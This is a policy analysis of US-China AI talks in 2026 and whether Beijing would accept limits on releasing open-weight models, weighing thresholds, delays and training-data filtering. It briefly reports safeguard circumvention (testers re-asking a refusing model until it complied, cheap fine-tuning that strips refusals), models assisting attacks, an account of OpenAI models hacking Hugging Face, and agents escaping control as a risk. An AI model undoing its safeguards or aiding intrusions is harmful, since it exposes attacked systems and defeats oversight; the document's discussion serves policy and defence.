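# Whether China would accept limits on releasing open-weight AI models in an agreement with the United States

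## Open-weight models and the US-China talks of 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download, run and alter the model. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. In 2026 the governments of China and the United States began official talks about the risks of AI. US officials have raised the risk of powerful models in the hands of groups that answer to no government, which directly concerns the publishing of weights. As of early December 2026 neither government has announced a limit on publishing weights, so whether China would accept one is a matter of judgement.

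### What publication changes

A modern language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers. The program is mostly standard, but the numbers are expensive to produce. During training, computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and then until it carries out tasks well. The model's abilities, such as writing code or finding a flaw in a web server, depend on those numbers. The largest models have a trillion of them or more, which still fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model that size takes a server with several advanced chips, which many companies, universities and criminal groups can buy or rent.

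The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Every request passes through servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so the provider can keep records, refuse some requests, ban a customer or switch the model off. Once the weights are published, people can run the model on their own machines, where the provider has none of these controls. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can undo this with further training that costs a tiny fraction of the original.

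Safeguards on closed models can also block defenders. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clement Delangue described such a case to the UN Security Council in September. Delangue runs Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing weights, which OpenAI's models had hacked that summer. He said that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open model from China. This is his own account, and his business depends on open models. But the problem he describes is real, because a request to probe a system for weaknesses looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker.

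A developer cannot take back model weights once others have downloaded them. If it later discovers a dangerous ability, it can delete the weights from its own page, but other people will still have their copies. It can also publish a safer version or forbid misuse in the licence, but users don't have to switch and criminals can ignore the licence. A release limit, meaning any rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing weights, therefore has to apply before publication, and it does nothing about models that are already out.

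News reports and Chinese officials often say "open-source" where "open-weight" would be more exact. Strictly, open source also requires publishing the training data and code, which most of these companies do not do.

### The Chinese developers and the gap

Four companies matter most. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. These companies do not publish the weights of every model; Alibaba, for example, has withheld those of some of its largest Qwen models. When a company does publish, it tends to train a model, offer hosted access, release the weights, and then start on the next model. The weights may come out weeks after hosted access begins or on the same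 day.

The best of these open models trail the best US models by some months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models overall had lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale, then measures the time between the first US model and the first Chinese model to reach a given level. Nearly all the leading Chinese models in that period were open-weight, so the figure is a fair guide to open models too. However, the estimate is almost a year old, which is a long time in AI, and a general scale can hide a larger or smaller gap in a particular skill such as hacking.

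Hacking is the AI skill that most changed the politics. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model that proved exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a system. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in May that he expected similar "step function" gains in models from Google and OpenAI. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, his department was by then working with the 11 largest US banks to make sure they fixed their vulnerabilities, and planned to do the same with smaller banks. Mythos also alarmed Beijing. US orders later restricted both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

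Those orders could work because Anthropic holds the weights. As an illustration, if Epoch's average lag applied to Mythos, a Chinese model would match it around November 2026. The shortest lag on record would put the date at August 2026, and the longest at June 2027. If the Chinese model's developer published its weights, no government could restrict the model afterwards.

### From Geneva to Beijing

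Officials of the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and did not meet again for two years. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to US technology restrictions. Neither mentioned open weights. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing that statement. If that is right, this one precedent is an encouraging sign that talks can produce results, but less so for limits on open weights, because nobody had to give up a product or a sale for the nuclear statement.

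President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 restarted the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up a dialogue between the governments, but it gave no agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, dated 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, beef, poultry and two new boards for trade and investment.

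Information about the US position in May comes from Bessent's remarks. He counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. He said they would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models … to non-state actors", meaning criminal groups, terrorist groups or individuals who act for no government. He thought they could begin within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable, and the talks began four months later.

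Bessent's reported words did not name open weights, so reading them as a demand about Chinese releases is an inference. It has some basis because publishing a model's weights spreads it to non-state actors more thoroughly than anything else does. But his words fit other dangers just as well, such as thieves copying the weights of a closed American model or a criminal group buying hosted access under a false name. Neither government has said that China agreed in May to discuss open weights.

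The two sides also started from different ideas of what the talks were for. Bessent told CNBC that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". On 14 May Cai Cuihong, a specialist in AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that China would not accept being brought into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She added that AI security should not become an all-purpose reason to treat civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security threats. Cai does not speak for the government, but she is well placed, and she evidently expected open models to come up in the talks and objected in advance.

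### September: New York and Washington

In July, several unnamed sources told Reuters that the two governments would hold AI talks before Xi's visit to the United States, planned for 24 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says in its last sentence that the teams also discussed AI. Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called it the first dialogue on AI between He and Bessent and placed it within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The officials who would discuss model releases in any later bargain are therefore the ones who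 already trade tariffs against purchases.

Bessent again gave more detail than Beijing did. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, reports what he told CNBC. He said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He hoped to begin work on protocols covering the main risks, among them AI agents that escape control and non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace. The American list still included non-state actors but did not name open weights, as before.

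According to Roytburg, Trump posted on the morning of 24 September that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China held the same position. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The visit nevertheless produced the firmest agreement of the year. A White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, a further exchange by November 2026 and a channel for communicating about incidents. China announced the same items on 26 September (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Both governments have publicly confirmed very little else in this story. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super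 intelligence", but the Chinese announcement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Neither announcement mentions open weights, and the White House did not define an incident. An incident channel deals with harm that has begun or is about to begin. The two governments could use it to warn each other that someone was using a published model in an attack, but it places no duty on the company that published the model. Within days, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A release limit agreed between two governments need not amount to global governance, but an official who opposed it could easily describe it that way.

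### November: Shenzhen and the missing round

The best Chinese preview of the November round came in early October from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss") the account cites an unnamed person close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. It names three likely subjects:

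- a shared way of grading AI risks, including what counts as a major one;
- the scope, deadlines and procedures for reporting incidents;
- fuller participation by China, and by other countries, in discussions of AI.

Open weights don't come up here either, but the work on grading risks could still lead to them. A rule that applied only to models above some measured level of danger would need the two governments to agree on what danger means, and according to the account, that definition should be settled before any more complicated rule.

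In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the public statements by officials in this record, this comes closest to the subject of release limits. However, two governments can compare their tests without promising to hold back a model that fails one, and "release" covers the launch of a closed model as well as the publication of weights. The Chinese account of a video call between Bessent and He four days before the speech, Xinhua's *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026), dealt only with trade.

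Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Chinese state media (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

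The news came only from Bessent, who told CNBC a day later, back in the United States, that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no such agreement, only Xi's general phrase about human control. Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would be very different commitments. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement is best treated as a US report that fits what Xi said but that China has not confirmed in detail.

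Bessent did discuss Chinese models in that interview, though not as a subject of the talks. He called them "dangerous", said attackers were using them in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. He did not say that the United States had asked China to restrict anything.

Whether the promised November round took place is unclear. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, and noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A week later, after the summit, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), still referred to the round only as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate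 session, a list of participants or a result, and there is no published agenda that could include open weights. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet in Shenzhen, and he planned to travel there with Trump, so he and his Chinese counterparts may have held the talks alongside the summit without announcing them, but the round may equally have been postponed.

Abiri argues that the incident channel was a good first step, and that the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their next chance to discuss that subject. Ng also reports that disputes over chips remain unresolved and that a trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

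## Whether to ask Beijing for limits at all

Neither government has publicly put open weights on the agenda, so a limit will probably come up only if Washington asks for one. The dialogue is a few months old, and if Beijing took the request as an attack on its AI industry, the incident channel and the exchange on testing could suffer too. That would be a loss for Washington even if the talks were never going to produce a deal. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) value the talks for the insight they give into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

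### The argument for a two-country limit

The case for asking Beijing for limits is that they work only if both countries keep to them. Dangerous abilities reach open models some months after closed ones, and published weights cross borders. If only the United States limits releases, Chinese weights stay available and users switch to them.

The lag between closed and open models is fairly well measured for hacking. The best source is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Its testers gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a seasoned expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The testers also tried the models on a simulated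 company network with no active defenders, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed Anthropic model almost seven months older. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Refusals hardly slowed the testers down. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined a task, they asked again until it complied.

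However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate Mythos, and AISI warned that its result does not show whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made. In the summer, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the next big Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, K3 was the best open model yet at offensive hacking and helped with attacks without refusing. But it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and failed the hardest levels of a test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Open models may therefore gain the abilities that most worry governments later than the average lag implies, and a limit agreed in time could still cover them.

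Open model weights cross borders. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models that people download from it come from Chinese companies, according to a June article in The Wire China by Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. OpenRouter's customers may well lean towards cheap models more than the market as a whole does, but the two figures together indicate that Chinese models are widely used outside China.

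Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers alone was unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. If Washington forbade US companies to publish any model above a certain score on hacking tests, a criminal would download Kimi K3 instead, and would probably have chosen it anyway because it is stronger than the American open models. Honest users would switch as well. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open models are often cheaper and that companies like being able to alter them and keep their data in-house, so closed American models would not win all of these users back.

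But the same facts show that China could, for now, remove most of the danger by limiting releases on its own, while the United States acting alone could remove very little. American participation is therefore needed mostly for political reasons, since Beijing is very unlikely to hold back its own companies while American ones publish freely. If American open models caught up, limits on them would also be needed to remove most of the danger.

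An agreement to limit open-weight releases can start with only the United States and China. By one count that Hedlin cites, US developers produced 59 significant AI models last year and Chinese developers produced 35, while France and Britain produced one each. Other countries may eventually need to join, since companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also publish weights.

Even a limit that both countries kept perfectly would only delay the spread of an ability. Thieves can steal weights, and other developers will eventually train models that can do the same things. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses it to fix the systems the models could attack.

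### Start with open models, or keep them out

Loke and Casper consider open-weight models an "unusually promising" subject for the two governments. Both governments want open models to thrive, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against the models. Both have also begun to look at the risks. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to check more thoroughly for security flaws, and a think tank close to the government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other dangers. In the United States, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper also think compliance would be easy to check because anyone can inspect published weights.

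They would begin with a working group of technical and policy experts that met regularly, with input from the leading developers, to compare concerns and good practices. If that went well, the group could draft shared standards for high-risk open models, and later perhaps red lines for both open and closed models.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want open-source policy kept out of the talks. They would accept experts discussing how to make open models safer, which they call an unsolved technical problem, but they oppose pressing China to restrict its releases. Chinese companies publish their models so that businesses at home and abroad will build on them, and Beijing would see a demand for restrictions as a disguised attempt to hold its industry back. The demand would also contradict US policy towards American open models.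 They also rule out a trade, such as better chips for China in return for fewer open releases.

In their version of the dialogue, each government shares what it knows about a short list of technical risks and then does what it thinks right, without negotiating. They model this on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's. They accept that release restrictions might come up eventually, but only after a gradual process has restored some trust.

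Both proposals start with experts comparing tests, and neither opens with a demand that China hold back a model. They differ on where the talks should lead, and here the nuclear precedent is a poor fit. A government is safer if it keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, whatever the other side does, but it gains much less from stopping its companies from publishing dangerous weights if the other country's companies keep publishing them. If each side acts only for its own reasons, a limit on open weights will work only if both happen to choose one at about the same time.

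However, MacCarthy and Schonander have better evidence on how Beijing would react. Cai Cuihong's warning in May against treating open-source models as a security threat is the response they predict. In a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi described a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open source, according to The Wire China (2026), although he also warned about AI's advance.

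One document supports Loke and Casper's position. On 23 July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, signed a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance" (The News International, *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*, 2026). The phrase does not commit anyone to a test or a delay, but both governments have endorsed the idea that open models need some security standard, and an American negotiator could start from there.

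### The case against any limit

Many companies would object to the United States even asking for limits. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying for the most expensive ones, force developers to compete, and let customers keep control of their data. They also say that outside researchers can examine open models and find their faults, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The signatories concede that altered versions of a published model are hard to trace, but they don't think the risks justify a prohibition.

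Nvidia has a stake in this, since it sells the chips that open models run on. Dario Amodei has a stake on the other side, because he runs Anthropic, whose closed models compete with cheap open ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he rejected the claim that open weights necessarily favour defenders. In his statement for Anthropic, he gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence against it took years. He does not want a ban, but he does want tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

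The argument from defence rests partly on the Hugging Face break-in. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped there, running on Hugging Face's own machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A limit on future releases would not have taken that model away, but it might hurt the victim of a later attack if the intruder had a much stronger model and the victim could get only an old open one. Some providers of closed models give special access to people who work on defence, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get. A limit would therefore need to come with better access for defenders. The companies' arguments are strong against a broad ban on open weights but much weaker against a delay for the few models that fail a test for dangerous abilities.

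### What Washington can do without Beijing

The most useful alternative is to repair software before attackers have the models to exploit it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, helps selected organisations secure their systems with Mythos. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, it had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese. Repairing software doesn't require Beijing's consent, and it also protects against closed models and human hackers. But a few months is a short time to repair old equipment in hospitals or water plants, and software patches can't protect people against a biological virus. Repairs would also work better alongside a release limit, which would give defenders more time to make them.

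Procurement bans serve another purpose. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order dates from 24 July but became public only on 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and national security systems are exempt. The order does not affect private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026).

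Congress may go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill that would bar the whole federal government from using Chinese models, and a clause in the Senate's defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers or anything substantially derived from those models. Neither was law in mid-October. Measures like these can protect government data and deprive Chinese companies of some customers, but they don't stop a criminal in a third country from downloading the weights.

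The Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, has the same weakness. Officials have considered adding Chinese AI developers over alleged distillation of American models, but Zhou found that by October they had not done so. A listing can slow a company's next model by making chips harder to buy, but it does not restrict weights that are already public. The department listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company has since published the GLM models that AISI tested.

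A more interesting idea is to control where people get models. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes letting cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face host foreign open models only if the models have passed US safety tests. Just Security carries a similar proposal and notes that China already makes developers submit their models for review before offering them to the Chinese public, so Beijing could hardly object in principle. The rule would give Chinese companies that want American customers a reason to test their models. But people can share weights through other channels, and those with the worst intentions would be the most willing to look for those channels.

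Finally, the United States could try to match China's open models with its own. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many in Silicon Valley prefer this to restrictions. In July the American start-up Reflection AI and similar companies pitched the administration a new framework for open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Reflection published its first open model in October. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that publish strong, safe open models.

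Such a programme could win back users. It could also reduce the danger if American researchers found safeguards that users cannot remove and Chinese companies adopted them. Without such safeguards, it would just add to the supply of powerful models.

### Washington's own policy

The administration's July 2025 plan calls for open models to be freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify, The Jerusalem Post reported. A year later, the US government set up a system for testing powerful models before release but left out open models.

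Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, according to Fortune (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The White House showed them the detailed framework on 4 August and does not plan to publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

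There is a practical reason to leave out Chinese companies. The framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, an Axios article, quotes a source familiar with the discussions as saying that "China doesn't care about that". Moonshot has little reason to give an unreleased model to American officials, who cannot force it to.

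That does not explain why American open models are exempt too, since Nvidia or Reflection could easily take part. The more likely reason is that the administration wants more open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that they had a "tremendous role" to play, according to The Standard. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering including open models too.

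For now, an American negotiator who asked Beijing for a release limit would be asking it to restrain its companies more than Washington restrains its own. Chinese officials would surely notice that, along with what else American officials say about these models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent complained about stolen intellectual property, an accusation Moonshot denies. In November he called Chinese models dangerous while arguing that American companies had to stay ahead. The security concern may still be sincere, but the unequal restraint and these statements make it easy for Beijing to treat a request about safety as a request about market share.

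### When asking is worth the cost

The most important condition is that Washington be ready to apply the same rule to American open models. Extending the testing framework to them would be a start. This may not convince Beijing if no American open model is strong enough for the rule to affect it. Hedlin warns that the proposal would then look like a pretext for crippling China's AI industry, and he is probably right. But a public rule that will bind American companies as their models improve is still a better starting point for talks than no rule.

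Washington also needs someone who can make the promise and carry it out. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single US institution clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or talks with other countries about AI risk. Bessent leads the talks, but the Treasury may not be able to stop an American company from publishing a model.

The request should cover specific dangerous capabilities that both sides can test for, and negotiators should keep it separate from the dispute over distillation. A general complaint about open models would conflict with Xi's public support for them and with Washington's own plan. A narrow request could build on the Asia-Pacific statement. Some Americans doubt that even a narrow request would work, and the Council on Foreign Relations has published an argument for pressuring China first.

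If Washington asks before the experts have compared tests, the two sides will have no agreed way to tell which models are dangerous. If it waits until a Chinese company has published a model that hacks as well as Mythos, a limit on that ability will come too late, and the effort would be better spent on repairs and on the next danger. The Kimi K3 results suggest that no Chinese company had published such a model by the summer, but they are several months old.

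A formal request for limits is not worth making unless Washington is willing to limit its own open releases, and in early December 2026 it does not meet that condition. If Trump asked Xi for a release limit in Miami this month, he would probably be refused and might damage the dialogue. Inviting Beijing to compare tests of open models would be much less risky, and both the Loke–Casper and the MacCarthy–Schonander proposals allow for it. While the two sides compare tests, Washington could decide whether it is willing to limit its own releases.

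## Which limit to ask for and how a breach would be noticed

A request to Beijing would have to specify what a company such as Moonshot could no longer do. The two governments could agree on a ban on releasing models above some level of danger, a fixed delay before release, filtering of the training data, a test that models must pass, a shared list of tests with no duty to withhold any model, or some combination of these. Chinese companies have already tried mild versions of several of these measures, though no agreement required it, so negotiators have some evidence to use.

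Much of that evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October 2026. It led all open-weight models on a general index of AI ability on 3 December, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### A ban above a capability threshold

Under this rule, a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and withholds the weights if the model scores above a set level. The two governments choose the tests and set the level. The developer can still sell hosted access to a model it withholds. For abilities above the level, this ban removes more risk than any other rule, because no lawful copy leaves servers that the developer or its partners control. Risk remains from stolen copies, misuse of hosted access, and all models below the level.

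Deciding where to set the limit is hard. Moonshot's own principle is that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). This kind of threshold rises whenever closed models get better at hacking, because it allows Moonshot to publish something nearly as good a few months later. The principle therefore keeps open models slightly behind closed ones but doesn't rule out any level of danger.

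A fixed threshold has the opposite problem. As models improve, every leading model may be above it after a year or two. Beijing could then fairly say that it had agreed to a narrow safety rule and ended up with a ban on its best open models. A fixed threshold would therefore need a review date, when the two sides could raise the threshold if defenders had caught up.

The choice of test matters as much as the threshold. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August, scored 84.5 on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above two closed American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). But it trailed both at turning a vulnerability into a working attack, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A threshold set at Fable 5's level would therefore have blocked the model's release under the first test but allowed it under the second.

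A threshold also has to leave a margin for what people do to a model after they download it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3 solved 33 percent of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained without any safety filtering solved 90.5 percent. K3's weights were already public by then. Few outsiders have Moonshot's skill or computing power, but any that do could start from the same weights. A model can therefore be under the threshold when it is released and still be a good starting point for one that would exceed it.

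A threshold now comes too late for the hacking ability that alarmed both governments this spring. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach that level. A threshold agreed in 2027 would have to sit above it, because nobody can withdraw its published weights. Such a threshold could still limit greater ability, since neither model completed AISI's hardest network and Anthropic has stronger models than Mythos 5.

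A breach would become apparent when someone downloaded the model, ran the agreed tests and got a score above the limit. The developer could dispute the score.

### A fixed delay

A delay rule lets the developer offer hosted access at once but makes it wait a set number of days before publishing the weights. Because the waiting period is fixed, nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is.

Chinese companies already wait briefly before publishing weights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 12 days after launch. In July it had promised K3's weights within 11 days of launch, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. If a rule had required a wait of, for example, 180 days, Moonshot could not have published K3.1 Pro's weights before 21 April 2027. The rule would have added 168 days without uncontrolled copies in circulation, giving defenders about five and a half more months to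 find and repair the flaws that the model can exploit.

The delay would also have widened the gap between open and closed models. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the first closed model with the same general score was 64 days old, by Raschka's count. Had they come out on 21 April instead, it would have been 232 days old. By AISI's comparison with a closed model from June, the gap in hacking was about five months in November, and the rule would have doubled it to about ten. Every open model would arrive 168 days later than it does now, so defenders would get the same extra time for each and the gaps would not keep growing.

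Hosted access would continue during the delay, and it is safer than published weights only if the host watches for misuse. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help CAISI and AISI with attacks in their joint tests, so it might also have helped a criminal with a Moonshot account. A delay agreement should therefore require the company to monitor use of the hosted model. When the delay ends, everyone gets the same model, and it is no less dangerous than before. That is tolerable for software flaws that defenders have repaired in the meantime, but much less so for biological knowledge.

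Whether the rule worked would depend on when the waiting period starts and what counts as a new model. The period should start when the general public can use the model, because if any hosted access counts, a company can open a quiet preview to a few customers months before the real launch and be free to publish the weights soon after it. K3.1 Pro shares its base with K3, so a rule that exempted updates would have let Moonshot publish K3.1 Pro immediately, although it was more than twice as good as K3 at writing attacks.

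Under the rule, people who rely on open weights would also usually be running a model that its developer had already replaced, which has a commercial cost for the developer. K3 went on sale on 16 July, so the developer could not have released its weights until 12 January 2027. By then, K3.1 Pro would have been available through hosted access for 81 days.

A delay for every model would be wasteful, since most models are no use to a hacker or a bioterrorist, but it would have the diplomatic advantage of restricting both American and Chinese companies from the start. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December. Raschka gives it a general score of 323, against 337 for China's K3.1 Pro. A threshold between those scores would at first restrict only the Chinese company.

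Releasing a model's weights before the permitted date would be the easiest breach to prove, because the weights would be on the internet and anyone who downloaded them could check that the model behaves like the hosted version.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering means removing dangerous material from a model's training data. A government could prescribe which subjects to remove, but in practice the developer would decide what falls under them. Filtering makes the published copies less dangerous, and the developer can keep to its usual release schedule.

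According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit vulnerabilities kept rising during training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the filtered model with a similar one trained without the removals, asking each to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the filtered version 81 percent and K3 33 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

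Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it removed fewer than ten of the about 57 percentage points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3. Even with filtering, K3.1 Pro is a far better hacking tool than K3. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 supports the same conclusion, because AISI tested the model that Moonshot had released, with the hacking material already removed.

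The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7 percent on a leading test of AI coding, just behind the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Filtering is therefore a compromise that requires little sacrifice from the company and gives the public only modest protection, at least in the form Moonshot chose. A company that also removed some ordinary programming material might cut the hacking score further, but it would have a worse product to sell.

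How long the effect lasts also matters, because anyone with the weights can train the model further to try to restore the missing ability. The most encouraging evidence comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biology that could be used for weapons as well as medicine. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

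Later work suggests that developers can do better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data of small language models and also suppressed the unwanted subject during training. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much new text as it did in models trained with filtering alone.

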